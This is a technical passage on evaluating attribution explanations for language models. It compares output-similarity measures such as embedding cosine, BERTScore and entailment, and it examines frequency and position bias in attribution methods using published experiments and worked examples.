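Averaging the vectors of an ordinary BERT model gives a poor measure of sentence similarity. Reimers and Gurevych tested this on seven datasets in which people had rated how closely related two sentences were. The rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines between sentence vectors averaged 0.548 for BERT, lower than the 0.613 for GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They then trained BERT on about a million sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The network encodes the two sentences separately as **u**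 and **v**, and a small classifier predicts the label from **u**, **v** and the absolute difference |**u** − **v**|. This training raised the correlation to 0.749, which is good enough for sorting many pairs but leaves plenty of room for error on any single pair.

Sentence-BERT compresses each text into a vector separately. A cross-encoder processes both texts together, so it can compare them word by word. Reimers and Gurevych tested both kinds of model on arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. Two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. On topics the models had not trained on, the larger cross-encoder reached a correlation of 0.603 and the larger Sentence-BERT reached 0.531.

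Sentence-BERT's advantage over a cross-encoder is speed, but this hardly matters in a removal test. Sentence-BERT finds the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences in about 5 seconds, while a cross-encoder needs 65 hours to make the roughly 50 million comparisons. At that rate, a cross-encoder could compare 1,000 new outputs with one original in about 5 seconds, or longer if the outputs run to many sentences.

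### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, keep the token vectors separate instead of averaging them. Their measure pairs each token in one text with the most similar token in the other. If **h**ᵢ are the token vectors of the original *y* and **h**′ⱼ those of the new output *y*′, then

$$P = \frac{1}{|y'|}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}'_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}'_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

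In BERTScore, as in ROUGE-L, added material lowers the precision *P* and missing material lowers the recall *R*. In an example from Zhang and colleagues with the reference sentence "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", but BERTScore can match "foreign" with "imported". An optional weight, similar to the one in TF-IDF, reduces the influence of common words.

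BERTScore still has difficulty with role reversals. Every word in "The patient saved the doctor" has an exact match in the original sentence, so the score falls only to the extent that the new context changes the token vectors. Zhang and colleagues report that BERTScore was more robust than other measures on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs designed to fool such comparisons. But BLEU and similar measures are easy to beat on such pairs.

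BERTScore also agreed better than BLEU with human judgements of systems translating into English for six of seven source languages. The exception was Turkish, where the correlation was 0.499 for BERTScore and 0.657 for BLEU, but there were only five systems to compare. These correlations are based on averages over whole test sets, so they are weaker evidence for a removal test, which compares individual outputs.

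Raw BERTScores fall within a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues rescale each score *F*₁ to (*F*₁ − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score of a million pairs of random sentences. If *b* were 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.94 would become 0.60. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the results, but it makes clear that a raw score of 0.94 is far from a perfect match.

### Entailment

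An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis together as input and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the neutral class). It should be able to distinguish the paraphrase from the reversal, because "the doctor saved the patient" implies "a physician rescued the patient" but not "the patient saved the doctor".

The sentence "The doctor saved the patient and then resigned" implies "The doctor saved the patient", but not the other way round. An evaluator who checks only whether the new output implies the original will therefore miss added content, and one who checks only the reverse will miss omissions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues check both directions and take the geometric mean of the two implication probabilities. If these are 0.98 and 0.05, the result is 0.22, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.52.

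Entailment works best on short factual statements. Two page-long stories almost never imply each other, so the score would be close to zero whether the ablation changed the whole plot or only the name of the hospital.

### Building an explanation with one measure and testing it with another

Attribution methods can also use these measures to compute their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' MExGen splits a document into sentences, drops one or a few at a time and has the model write a new output from each shortened version. A scalarizer turns each new output into a number, and sentences whose removal lowers this number get high scores. MExGen then divides the top sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process, which avoids using queries on unimportant passages. In the paper's illustration, the model answers a question about Beyoncé's birthplace with "She was born and raised in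 Houston". The scalarizer gives 1.0 to a new output identical to this answer, 0.4 to "She was born in Houston" and 0.01 to "Not in the context".

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scalarizers. One rescores the original output and takes its average log-probability per token. The other five use only the new text:

- the cosine between sentence embeddings
- BERTScore
- the log-odds of entailment in both directions
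- BARTScore, the average log-probability that a second language model gives the original output after reading the new one
- SUMM, which does almost the same with a summarisation model

The tasks were summarising news articles from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and answering questions about short passages from SQuAD. The main experiments used four models with 306 million to 20 billion parameters, and 500 or 1,000 examples per combination. The table shows the average rank correlation between explanations built with the log-probability and those built with each text-only measure.

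| Text-only measure | DistilBART, XSUM summaries | Flan-T5-Large, SQuAD questions |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Embedding cosine | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Entailment | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| SUMM | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore | 0.43 | 0.38 |

The text-only measures agree much better with one another. Explanations built with BERTScore correlated with those built with the embedding cosine at 0.91 on the summaries and 0.82 on the questions. The measures agree partly because they score the same regenerated text, while the log-probability scores the original.

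The low correlations on SQuAD overstate the disagreement. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also computed the cosine similarity between the same lists of scores, and it was between 0.82 and 0.86. The answer to a factual question usually depends on one or two places in the passage. If two explanations both give those places most of the weight, their cosine similarity is high, but their rank correlation can still be low because it also depends on the order of the words that hardly matter.

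Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the explanations by removing the highest-ranked parts of each document, up to 20 per cent of its tokens, and measuring the change in the output. An explanation generally did best when the test used the same measure that had produced it. Explanations built with the log-probability did well on every measure, so they recommend using it when the model provides probabilities. Of the text-only measures, BERTScore came closest to the log-probability, and the embedding cosine was about as close.

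This advantage can affect comparisons between methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked Granite-3.3-8B, a small IBM model, to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary it had written. On XSUM, when log-probability was used both to build MExGen's explanation and to test the two methods, the area under the curve of output change (higher is better) was 18.9 for MExGen and 9.5 for the model's own ranking. When BARTScore was used for both, the areas were 15.4 and 12.4. MExGen's lead fell from about 100 per cent to 24 per cent, and it had the advantage of being tested with its own measure in both cases.

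That benefit doesn't account for all of MExGen's success. On both XSUM and SQuAD, MExGen explanations built with BERTScore and tested with the log-probability still outperformed those from PartitionSHAP, a Shapley-based method that explains the log-probability directly.

In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought the BERTScore explanations better showed how the model had produced its summary, while 35 per cent chose the log-probability explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that having only the text may therefore be no disadvantage in some cases. But the participants could judge only how plausible the highlights looked, and the log-probability explanations did better in the removal tests.

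### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness of generated text

Rezaee and colleagues choose one target sentence *y*_T from the output and ask which prompt sentences led to it, instead of comparing whole texts. Their method, ESCI, trains a small network to assign low "energy" to real pairs of prompts and responses from the model under study and high energy to mismatched pairs. A second network learns to select prompt sentences so that they have low energy when paired with the target sentence and the rest of the prompt has high energy. Training takes 20,000 queries to the model, after which explaining a prompt takes none. Their version of LIME needs 1,000 queries per prompt, so the two methods use the same number of queries at 20 prompts.

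To evaluate a selection *x*_S, they regenerate the output once from the selected sentences and once from all the others. If *F* measures how much of the target sentence survives, then

$$S = F(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T), \qquad C = F(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T), \qquad \text{Gap} = S - C$$

Here *S* is generative sufficiency and *C* is generative comprehensiveness, and a good explanation has a large gap.

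Rezaee and colleagues use three versions of *F*. The entailment version, which they treat as the gold standard, tests whether the new text implies the target sentence. The cosine version takes the highest cosine similarity between any sentence in the new text and the target sentence. The log-probability version rescores the target sentence instead of generating new text, on a scale from 0 for an empty prompt to 1 for the full prompt.

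The experiments used WikiBio. Each prompt contained separate facts about a person and an instruction to write a biography using only those facts. The gaps are for Llama-3.1-8B. Four of the methods use a language model to score the importance of each prompt sentence.

| Source of the explanation | Entailment | Cosine | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
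| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.083 | −0.015 | −0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (its own output) | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.050 | −0.010 | −0.064 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching, which looks for prompt facts whose words reappear in the output, ranks sixth on entailment, second on cosine and first on log-probability. Rezaee and colleagues attribute its high scores to word overlap with the target sentence. That may be right, but the model was told to use only the listed facts, so a fact that reappears almost word for word is very likely the source. Rezaee and colleagues also call string matching a "quasi-ground truth" for this dataset. Its low entailment score may therefore reflect a problem with the entailment measure.

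The ranking also changes with the model under study. ESCI did better than self-explanation on entailment for Llama, but not for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma's explanations of its own biographies had the largest entailment gap of these methods, 0.289 compared with 0.228 for ESCI, but their cosine gap was −0.065.

One weakness of the entailment score is that it leaves out the neutral class. It computes

$$F_{\text{NLI}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{ent}}}}{e^{z_{\text{ent}}} + e^{z_{\text{con}}}}$$

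where *z*_ent and *z*_con are the entailment model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction. Take a new biography that doesn't mention the person's birthplace, and a target sentence that does. The correct answer is neutral, and the raw scores might be −2 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −3 for contradiction. With all three classes, the probability of entailment is 0.002. Without the neutral class it is 0.73, so the score suggests that the missing fact largely survived.

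Results for the attention-based methods suggest that this happens in practice. Rezaee and colleagues select every sentence with a positive score. Attention weights are always positive, so these methods should select the entire prompt and leave no facts for the comprehensiveness test. Yet both attention methods scored 0.859 for comprehensiveness on Gemma, while the other four methods that use the model's internals scored 0.547 to 0.656. A biography written from no facts is unlikely to imply the target sentence, so the high score probably comes from treating missing information as agreement.

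### Facts the model can supply from memory

Rezaee and colleagues instead suggest that comprehensiveness never fell very low for any method because models can write plausible text from memory after the evidence is gone. For example, a model may write that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw even if the prompt no longer contains her birthplace.

Rescoring has the same problem, as Trinh and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on the documents in question. Regeneration adds another problem, because an incorrect guess can still be similar to the original. If the model changes a little-known Polish chemist's birthplace from Warsaw to Kraków, the two sentences will probably have a high cosine similarity, but an entailment model should detect the contradiction.

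An evaluator can estimate how much of the biography comes from the model's memory by giving it only the person's name and comparing the output with the original. If 60 per cent of the target facts still appear, removing any one of them from the prompt will probably have little effect. Using invented people largely prevents recall, although the model can still guess a nationality from a surname.

### What the cosine misses

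Averaging makes small but important changes hard to detect. For example, an encoder might give every word a fixed vector of the same length, at right angles to all the others. In a 100-word output with no repeated words, deleting a "not" would then lower the cosine only to 0.995. Changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams would lower it to 0.99, and swapping "doctor" and "patient" would leave it at exactly 1, as with word counts.

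Real encoders can do better because each token's vector depends on its context. However, averaging gives "not" no more weight than any other token. Training on contradictions doesn't guarantee a low cosine either, since Sentence-BERT's classifier can recognise a contradiction from a few coordinates of the difference vector, even when the two sentence vectors are otherwise almost the same. Encoders differ in how well they detect reversed claims, so an evaluator should test the encoder on some of the model's own outputs by reversing a claim in one copy, paraphrasing it in another, and checking which copy scores as more similar to the original.

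Texts on the same topic can also score high even when their claims differ, and some encoders are trained to do this. Reimers and Gurevych trained one version of Sentence-BERT to place sentences from the same section of a Wikipedia article closer together than sentences from different sections. In one example, a sentence about the broadcaster Alice Arnold joining a BBC drama company in 1988 should be closer to one about media attention in 2012 than to one about her playing golf. This is useful for sorting documents, but in a removal test it would give two unrelated stories about doctors a high similarity score.

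Encoders also have a length limit. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and software often cuts off any text beyond that without a warning. The score for a 2,000-token story would then depend only on roughly the first quarter, so a completely different ending would not change it.

Word frequency can also distort the cosine. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. The expected cosine fell by 0.0096 each time a word's frequency doubled, so a word about a thousand times as common as another would score about 0.10 lower. Cosine therefore understates the similarity of common words. The result concerns the vectors of individual words, so it is more relevant to BERTScore than to the average over a whole text. BERTScore's optional weighting should reduce the effect.

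### The dispute over cosine similarity

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection. They studied linear models that recommend items by predicting a user's interest from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, every dot product and recommendation stays the same, but the cosine between the items rises to 0.995. Using 0.1 instead of 10 lowers it to 0.10.

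The way training penalises large numbers determines whether it fixes the scale. Steck and colleagues show that if the penalty applies to the product of the two matrices of vectors, any such rescaling is an equally good solution. In an extreme case, the cosine between any two different items is zero. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, the cosines are unique, but not necessarily good measures of meaning. They prove the result only for linear models, but expect similar or larger problems in deep networks.

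Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training. If the training objective keeps every vector at length 1, individual coordinates can no longer be rescaled. The cosine then gives the same ranking as ordinary distance, because ‖**a** − **b**‖² = 2 − 2 cos(**a**, **b**). This is compatible with the original paper, in which Steck and colleagues suggest training on the cosine as one remedy. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) supports the broader criticism. Any invertible linear transformation preserves the information in a set of embeddings but can change their cosines, so the paper recommends quantities that these transformations leave unchanged.

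The objection applies in principle to the version of Sentence-BERT described above. Its classifier multiplies **u**, **v** and |**u** − **v**| by a matrix of weights, so making one coordinate ten times larger and the corresponding weights ten times smaller would leave every prediction the same. Reimers and Gurevych also describe a version that trains on the cosine directly, which rules out this rescaling. In either case, a published encoder has fixed coordinates, so everyone who uses it gets the same cosine for the same two texts. Correlations with human ratings are good evidence that this cosine tracks meaning, but only for texts like the ones people rated, which were mostly single sentences.

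### Giving the scores a scale

A cosine of 0.80 between the original and the regenerated output is hard to interpret without reference points. One is *S*₀, the average similarity between repeated outputs from the full prompt. Another is the average similarity *b* between unrelated texts, as in the rescaled BERTScore. If *S*₁ is the average similarity between outputs from the full and the ablated prompts, then

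$$\text{share of similarity retained} = \frac{S_1 - b}{S_0 - b}$$

Suppose that *S*₀ is 0.88 and *S*₁ is 0.80 for the doctor prompt. If the reference point is random web pages, with an average cosine of 0.10 with the original story, the share retained is 0.90, and the ablation seems to have changed little. If the reference point is other stories about doctors, with an average cosine of 0.70, the share is 0.56. Other stories about doctors are the better reference point for a removal test because using them subtracts the similarity that comes from the topic alone. But if the explanatory tokens determine the topic, as "doctor" and "patient" probably do, the share could fall below zero, so the evaluator should report the result for both reference points.

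Comparing individual sentences instead of whole texts makes it easier to detect a single matching sentence. If a new output has ten sentences whose vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, and one sentence is identical to the target, the cosine between the target and the average of all ten vectors is only 0.32. Rezaee and colleagues take the highest cosine over the sentences, which here is 1. Comparing sentences also keeps each text within the encoder's length limit. However, a longer output has more chances to contain a similar sentence, so the unrelated texts should be about as long as the new output.

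The sentence most similar to the target can still mean the opposite. An evaluator can use cosine similarity to find the closest sentence, then check entailment in both directions, including the neutral class. This check needs to account for whom the pronouns refer to, because "she" in "She recovered within a week" could be the doctor in one story and the patient in the other.

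## Frequency bias in the selected tokens

Frequency bias is an attribution method's tendency to select the same tokens whatever the prompts are about. For example, a method might rank the full stop as the most important token in 40 per cent of prompts. A removal test can miss this pattern because it usually scores an explanation one prompt at a time, and the pattern only shows over hundreds of prompts. Frequency bias is unrelated to word overlap between outputs.

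### Counting the selections

Three frequencies are easy to confuse: how often an attribution method picks a word as the top token, how often the word appears in the prompts, and how often it appears in the language. In the doctor prompt, "a" accounts for two of the nine tokens, or 22 per cent, but it makes up only roughly 2 per cent of words in English. To detect a bias, the evaluator compares a word's share of selections with its share of the prompt tokens. Its frequency in the language only matters for the separate question of whether a method favours rare or common words.

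When prompts differ in length, the evaluator should calculate each token category's share within each prompt, then average those shares across prompts. Suppose one prompt has 10 tokens and no punctuation, and another has 90 tokens, 18 of them punctuation marks. Punctuation makes up 18 per cent of all the tokens, but the expected share for a method that picks one token per prompt at random is 10 per cent, because it would never select punctuation in the first prompt and would select it a fifth of the time in the second.

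The Jensen–Shannon distance turns the gap between the two sets of shares into one number. If *P* holds the shares in the prompts, *Q* the shares among the selected tokens and *M* the average of the two, then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with nothing in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it is the same in both directions and stays finite when a method never selects one kind of token.

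Suppose that punctuation makes up 12 per cent of the tokens and 40 per cent of the top selections. Then *P* is (0.12, 0.88), *Q* is (0.40, 0.60) and *M* is (0.26, 0.74). The two divergences are 0.086 and 0.067 bits, their average is 0.077, and the square root is 0.28. (Natural logarithms would give 0.23, so a paper needs to state the base.)

The distance doesn't show the direction of the bias. A method that never selected punctuation in these prompts would get nearly the same score, 0.25, despite having the opposite bias. The largest possible value also depends on the number of categories. If all categories are equally common and a method always selects the same one, the distance is 0.56 with two categories and 0.92 with twenty. An evaluator should therefore report the shares along with the distance.

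### A task with nothing to learn

In real text, a method may select full stops often because the model relies on them. Kamp and colleagues tried to rule this out with three artificial datasets, in which every input had 20 tokens and a random label. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops at random, and another mixed full stops and commas. The third put different punctuation marks in random order, using each mark once. Each dataset had 8,000 inputs for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

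They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, ten times each with different random seeds, and recorded the token that each of six attribution methods ranked highest. Two methods, LIME and Partition SHAP, alter the input and observe the effect. Vanilla gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's embedding, and Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. The last two methods multiply these gradient scores by the input.

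Kamp and colleagues counted the selections by position (position bias) and by word or mark (lexical bias), and computed three measures for each method *a*:

$$\text{Bias-agg}_a = \mathrm{JS}(P_a, U)$$

$$\text{Bias-cons}_a = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JS}\left(P_a^{(i)}, P_a^{(j)}\right)$$

$$\text{Bias-attr}_a = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{a' \neq a}\mathrm{JS}(P_a, P_{a'})$$

Here *P*ₐ is the distribution of the method's selections over all ten runs, and *U* is the uniform distribution that an unbiased method would produce. Bias-agg is the distance between them. Bias-cons compares the 45 pairs of runs, so a low value means the random seed made little difference. Bias-attr compares the method with the other five.

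These are the Bias-agg values, averaged over the six methods:

| Dataset | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Lexical, BERT | Lexical, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the", full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The small lexical values can still reflect a noticeable preference. When there are only two marks to choose from, the value of 0.10 that Integrated Gradients got on ModernBERT corresponds to picking one of them about 62 per cent of the time.

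ModernBERT had the lower position bias in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the lower lexical bias in 15. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off. Two models are few for such a claim, and the design produces some of the pattern by itself. If a method always picks the exclamation mark and the exclamation mark can be anywhere, its selections will be spread evenly over the positions. A strong lexical bias therefore forces the position bias down. The individual methods show the same pattern on the dataset of different punctuation marks:

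| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Lexical, BERT | Lexical, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

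On ModernBERT, vanilla gradient mostly selected tokens by type of punctuation mark here. When only full stops and commas were available, it selected them by position instead, usually at the start of the input, with a position bias of 0.66 and a lexical bias of 0.01.

The random seed mattered about as much as the method. The average distance between two runs was 0.26 for BERT and 0.21 for ModernBERT when measured by position, and 0.19 and 0.23 when measured by word or mark. Kamp and colleagues compared the runs with simulated ones that picked positions at random. For every model, method and dataset, the real runs differed from one another by more than chance would explain. So individual runs favor certain tokens, but this test doesn't show that different runs favor the same ones.

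The method furthest from the other five was also the furthest from the uniform distribution in all six comparisons for position and in four of six for words and marks. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be biased. The pattern partly follows from the measures themselves, because if most methods are close to uniform, a method far from uniform is also far from them.

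### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the same task

A method with a strong bias should look unfaithful on a task like this, so Kamp and colleagues used the third dataset to check whether sufficiency and comprehensiveness would show vanilla gradient to be unfaithful. They swap the two definitions in their text, but their formulas are the usual ones. For all methods and both models, sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00 and comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01. Vanilla gradient scored zero on both, as did several other methods.

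An evaluator who looked only at sufficiency would have rated the most biased method as faithful. Its sufficiency of zero is normally excellent, because it means that the selected token preserved the whole prediction, but here the prediction hardly depended on the input. A comparison with random tokens would have revealed the problem, because they would have scored just as well.

The near-zero scores also suggest that this bias comes from tiny differences between them, because a top-1 count forces a method to choose a token even when none has any real effect. This doesn't mean that the same method would choose a full stop over a token with a strong effect.

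### A task with a signal

Kamp and colleagues therefore also trained both models to detect causal statements, such as sentences with "because" or "as a result of". Each input consisted of three sentences that were all causal or all non-causal, and every trio appeared in all six orders. If the model relies on the same sentence regardless of order, the top token should fall in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. Both models achieved F1 scores above 0.98 on this task.

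The biases were smaller. With BERT, the selections leaned slightly toward the last sentence, especially in non-causal inputs. With ModernBERT, Bias-agg was between 0.01 and 0.03 on non-causal inputs. On causal inputs it was 0.01 for LIME and 0.11 for Partition SHAP, the value a method would get by picking one of the three positions about 46 per cent of the time. Both methods explained the same trained models, so a model's own preference for one position could explain a lean toward it, but not the difference between the methods.

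The selected words also differed. With BERT, LIME mostly selected causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken". With ModernBERT, Integrated Gradients also selected punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate". The methods selected more punctuation and function words (words like "the" and "of" that mainly serve the grammar) when the inputs were non-causal. No single word makes a text non-causal, but the methods again had to select some words.

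### Evidence from generative models

BERT and ModernBERT are classifiers, and their biases may not carry over to models that write text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven generative models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but on four English classification tasks, where the answer is a label. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's support for its original label remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beat, so chance would give 50 per cent.

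When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had a win rate below 50 per cent. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradient attribution, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. On a review containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", for example, the gradient scores for Llama 3.1 8B were higher for "a" than for the adjectives, and the explanation lost to every random set.

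Gradient attribution isn't always this poor. For the same Llama model, its win rate was 46.0 per cent on film reviews and 97.2 per cent on e-SNLI. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate ranged from 14.7 to 68.6 per cent depending only on the wording of the instruction. GPT-2's accuracy in that test was 31 to 34 per cent with three possible answers, which is about chance level, much like Kamp and colleagues' classifiers on random labels.

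Position matters in generative models too. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) computed Shapley values for the prompts of a LLaMA model that predicted star ratings for 50 reviews. The tokens at the end of the prompt had the largest values. The paper attributes this to grammar, since the last words help determine what kind of word can come next. To correct for it, the researchers subtracted each token's average value for the other possible ratings. For example, if the final word of the prompt scores 3.0 for "five" and averages 2.9 for the other ratings, while "delicious" in the review scores 0.8 and averages −0.4, the subtraction leaves 0.1 for the final word and 1.2 for "delicious". This correction requires a short list of alternative answers, which a task like the doctor story doesn't have.

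Attention favours the start of the prompt instead. Kamp and colleagues cite Xiao and colleagues (2023), who found that large language models give strong attention to the first tokens of an input regardless of their meaning. An attribution method based on raw attention weights would therefore rank those tokens highly in almost every prompt. Kamp and colleagues also cite Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), who found that the first informative word of a span received the most attention, so position alone doesn't always determine which tokens rank highly.

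Little evidence exists on whether attribution methods favour rare or common words. *Towards Explainability in NLP* (2022) compared words whose importance scores were in the top 30 per cent with all words of the same part of speech. The important words often had a lower average frequency in the training data, but the medians hardly differed and the results varied across datasets and models, so the paper calls the relationship uncertain. This pattern suggests that a few extremely common words account for the difference in means.

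*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) asked language models to identify the author or genre of literary texts, first with stop words (a standard list of very common words) masked, then with the same number of random words masked instead. The results suggest that the models use less frequent words at least as much as stop words. If that holds elsewhere, a faithful method should give rarer words at least as much weight as common ones, and a preference for rarer words wouldn't by itself be a bias.

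### Artefact or cause

A method that selects function words may be wrong about the model, or the model may depend on those words. Deleting "not" from "Do not mention the hospital" reverses the instruction. In the doctor prompt, "his" indicates that the doctor is a man, which can determine a name and every later pronoun in the story. Chang and colleagues consider a top score for "his" clearly undesirable, but this is a judgement about plausibility, and testing whether the score is faithful requires removing the word and comparing the stories.

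Both explanations apply to an example in Mohammadi (2024), *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*. The prompt offers flight A, which costs $200 and takes five hours, and flight B, which costs $350 and takes two hours. It ends "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The table shows results for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. The Shapley values are computed from many versions of the prompt in which underscores replace some of the words. The last column gives each word's effect in the complete prompt, measured by replacing only that word. Both measures are in log-odds, and positive numbers favour flight A.

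| Word | Shapley value | Effect in the complete prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "B." (in the instruction) | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "B:" (label of the second flight) | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "or" | −0.72 | −3.06 |
| "2 hours" | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "5 hours" | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$200" | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "$350" | −0.03 | 1.50 |

By Shapley value, "or" ranks third in the whole prompt, above every price and travel time. Removing "or" from the complete prompt also has a larger effect than removing any price or time, so its high score is justified rather than a sign of bias toward common words, unless "A _ B" confuses the model. However, the method underrates the prices and times, because their Shapley values include many prompts with most of the words missing, where "$200" alone means little.

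Layout can have similar effects. With five extra blank lines after the question, the probability that another model, Gemma 4 12B, would choose the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.593. An explanation of its answer that highlighted line breaks might therefore be correct, even though it would look absurd.

Other experiments suggest that models depend on inconspicuous tokens. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) deleted stop words and punctuation from the inputs of several language models, which lowered their accuracy on both a general-knowledge test and a long-context test. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) limited models to the internal representations of a fixed number of tokens from the prompt's worked examples. Models restricted to content words did worse than models given the same number of random tokens, so the stop words and the prompt's template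 words must have carried much of the information.

The marks themselves may not carry information in the prompt. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) tested which tokens a model needs by setting their internal representations to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, the model could still answer a question when almost everything except the full stops and question marks was set to zero. By those layers, a full stop's representation has absorbed information from the words before it. An attribution method that uses internal signals could therefore correctly show that the model uses the full stop's position, even if deleting the full stop from the prompt hardly changed the answer because the model stored the same information elsewhere. The pattern was weaker in the other two models tested. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but never both necessary and sufficient.

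### Matching the random tokens

A skewed count is therefore a warning sign, but a removal test is needed to determine whether the selections are justified. The usual random baseline, as in Basu and Chakraborty's test, matches only the number of tokens, so a gap between the method and the baseline could come from the particular tokens the method chose or from their type and position. For example, a method that always selects the last noun could beat random tokens even though its selections don't depend on the model.

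A matched baseline draws random tokens from those that resemble the selected ones. Evaluators could adapt the method used in *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how models process rare words. The study paired each rare token with a common one of about the same length, the same part of speech, the same position in the sentence (beginning, middle or end) and, where possible, the same grammatical role. Rare tokens occurred fewer than 100 times in a large collection of web text, and common tokens more than 10,000 times. In a removal test, the frequency should match too, so the control for a selected full stop near the end of a prompt would be another common punctuation mark near the end.

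The evaluator needs both baselines, because a whole kind of token can matter. Suppose a method often selects punctuation marks, and the evaluator measures the average drop in the output's log-probability, in nats, in three different models:

| Tokens removed | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected marks | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Other marks in similar positions | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
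| Random tokens of any kind | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In model A, the selected punctuation marks matter less than an average token, so the selections are an artefact. Model B depends on punctuation in general, so the preference for punctuation is justified, but the method barely distinguishes one mark from another. In model C, the method has found the particular marks that the model relies on. With only the matched baseline, the evaluator would see almost no gap for A or B and might wrongly dismiss both.

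Short prompts often have no suitable controls. In the doctor prompt, the only possible controls for "doctor" are the nouns "story" and "patient", and "patient" may itself be an explanatory token. The evaluator can pool many prompts and compare all the selected nouns with all the unselected nouns of similar frequency and position. Results also depend on how tokens are removed. On e-SNLI, attention's win rate for Llama 3.2 was 86.4 per cent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other tokens but 42.6 per cent when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. Their test measures only sufficiency, which puts words like "not" at a disadvantage because they mean little on their own.

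### Filtering tokens beforehand

Some researchers avoid the problem by excluding certain tokens from the attribution. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model's written explanation depends on the same parts of the prompt as its answer. They computed attribution scores for the answer and for the explanation, then measured the rank correlation between the two sets. To reduce noise, they excluded a list of "skip tokens".

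Chat prompts contain markers that show where each message starts and ends, and these could score highly for any output. Suppose a prompt has three content words, and the answer and the explanation rank them in opposite orders, giving a rank correlation of −1. If three markers take the top three ranks in both lists, in the same order, the correlation over all six tokens is 0.77, and the explanation would seem consistent with the answer only because of the markers.

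Excluding punctuation is harder to justify, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it does so. The main text gives punctuation as an example of a skip token, and one appendix says that a list of formatting and punctuation tokens was left out. Another appendix lists only structural and formatting tokens as excluded and says that punctuation and stop words stay in because they may reflect how the model reasons. Readers therefore can't tell which filter produced the results.

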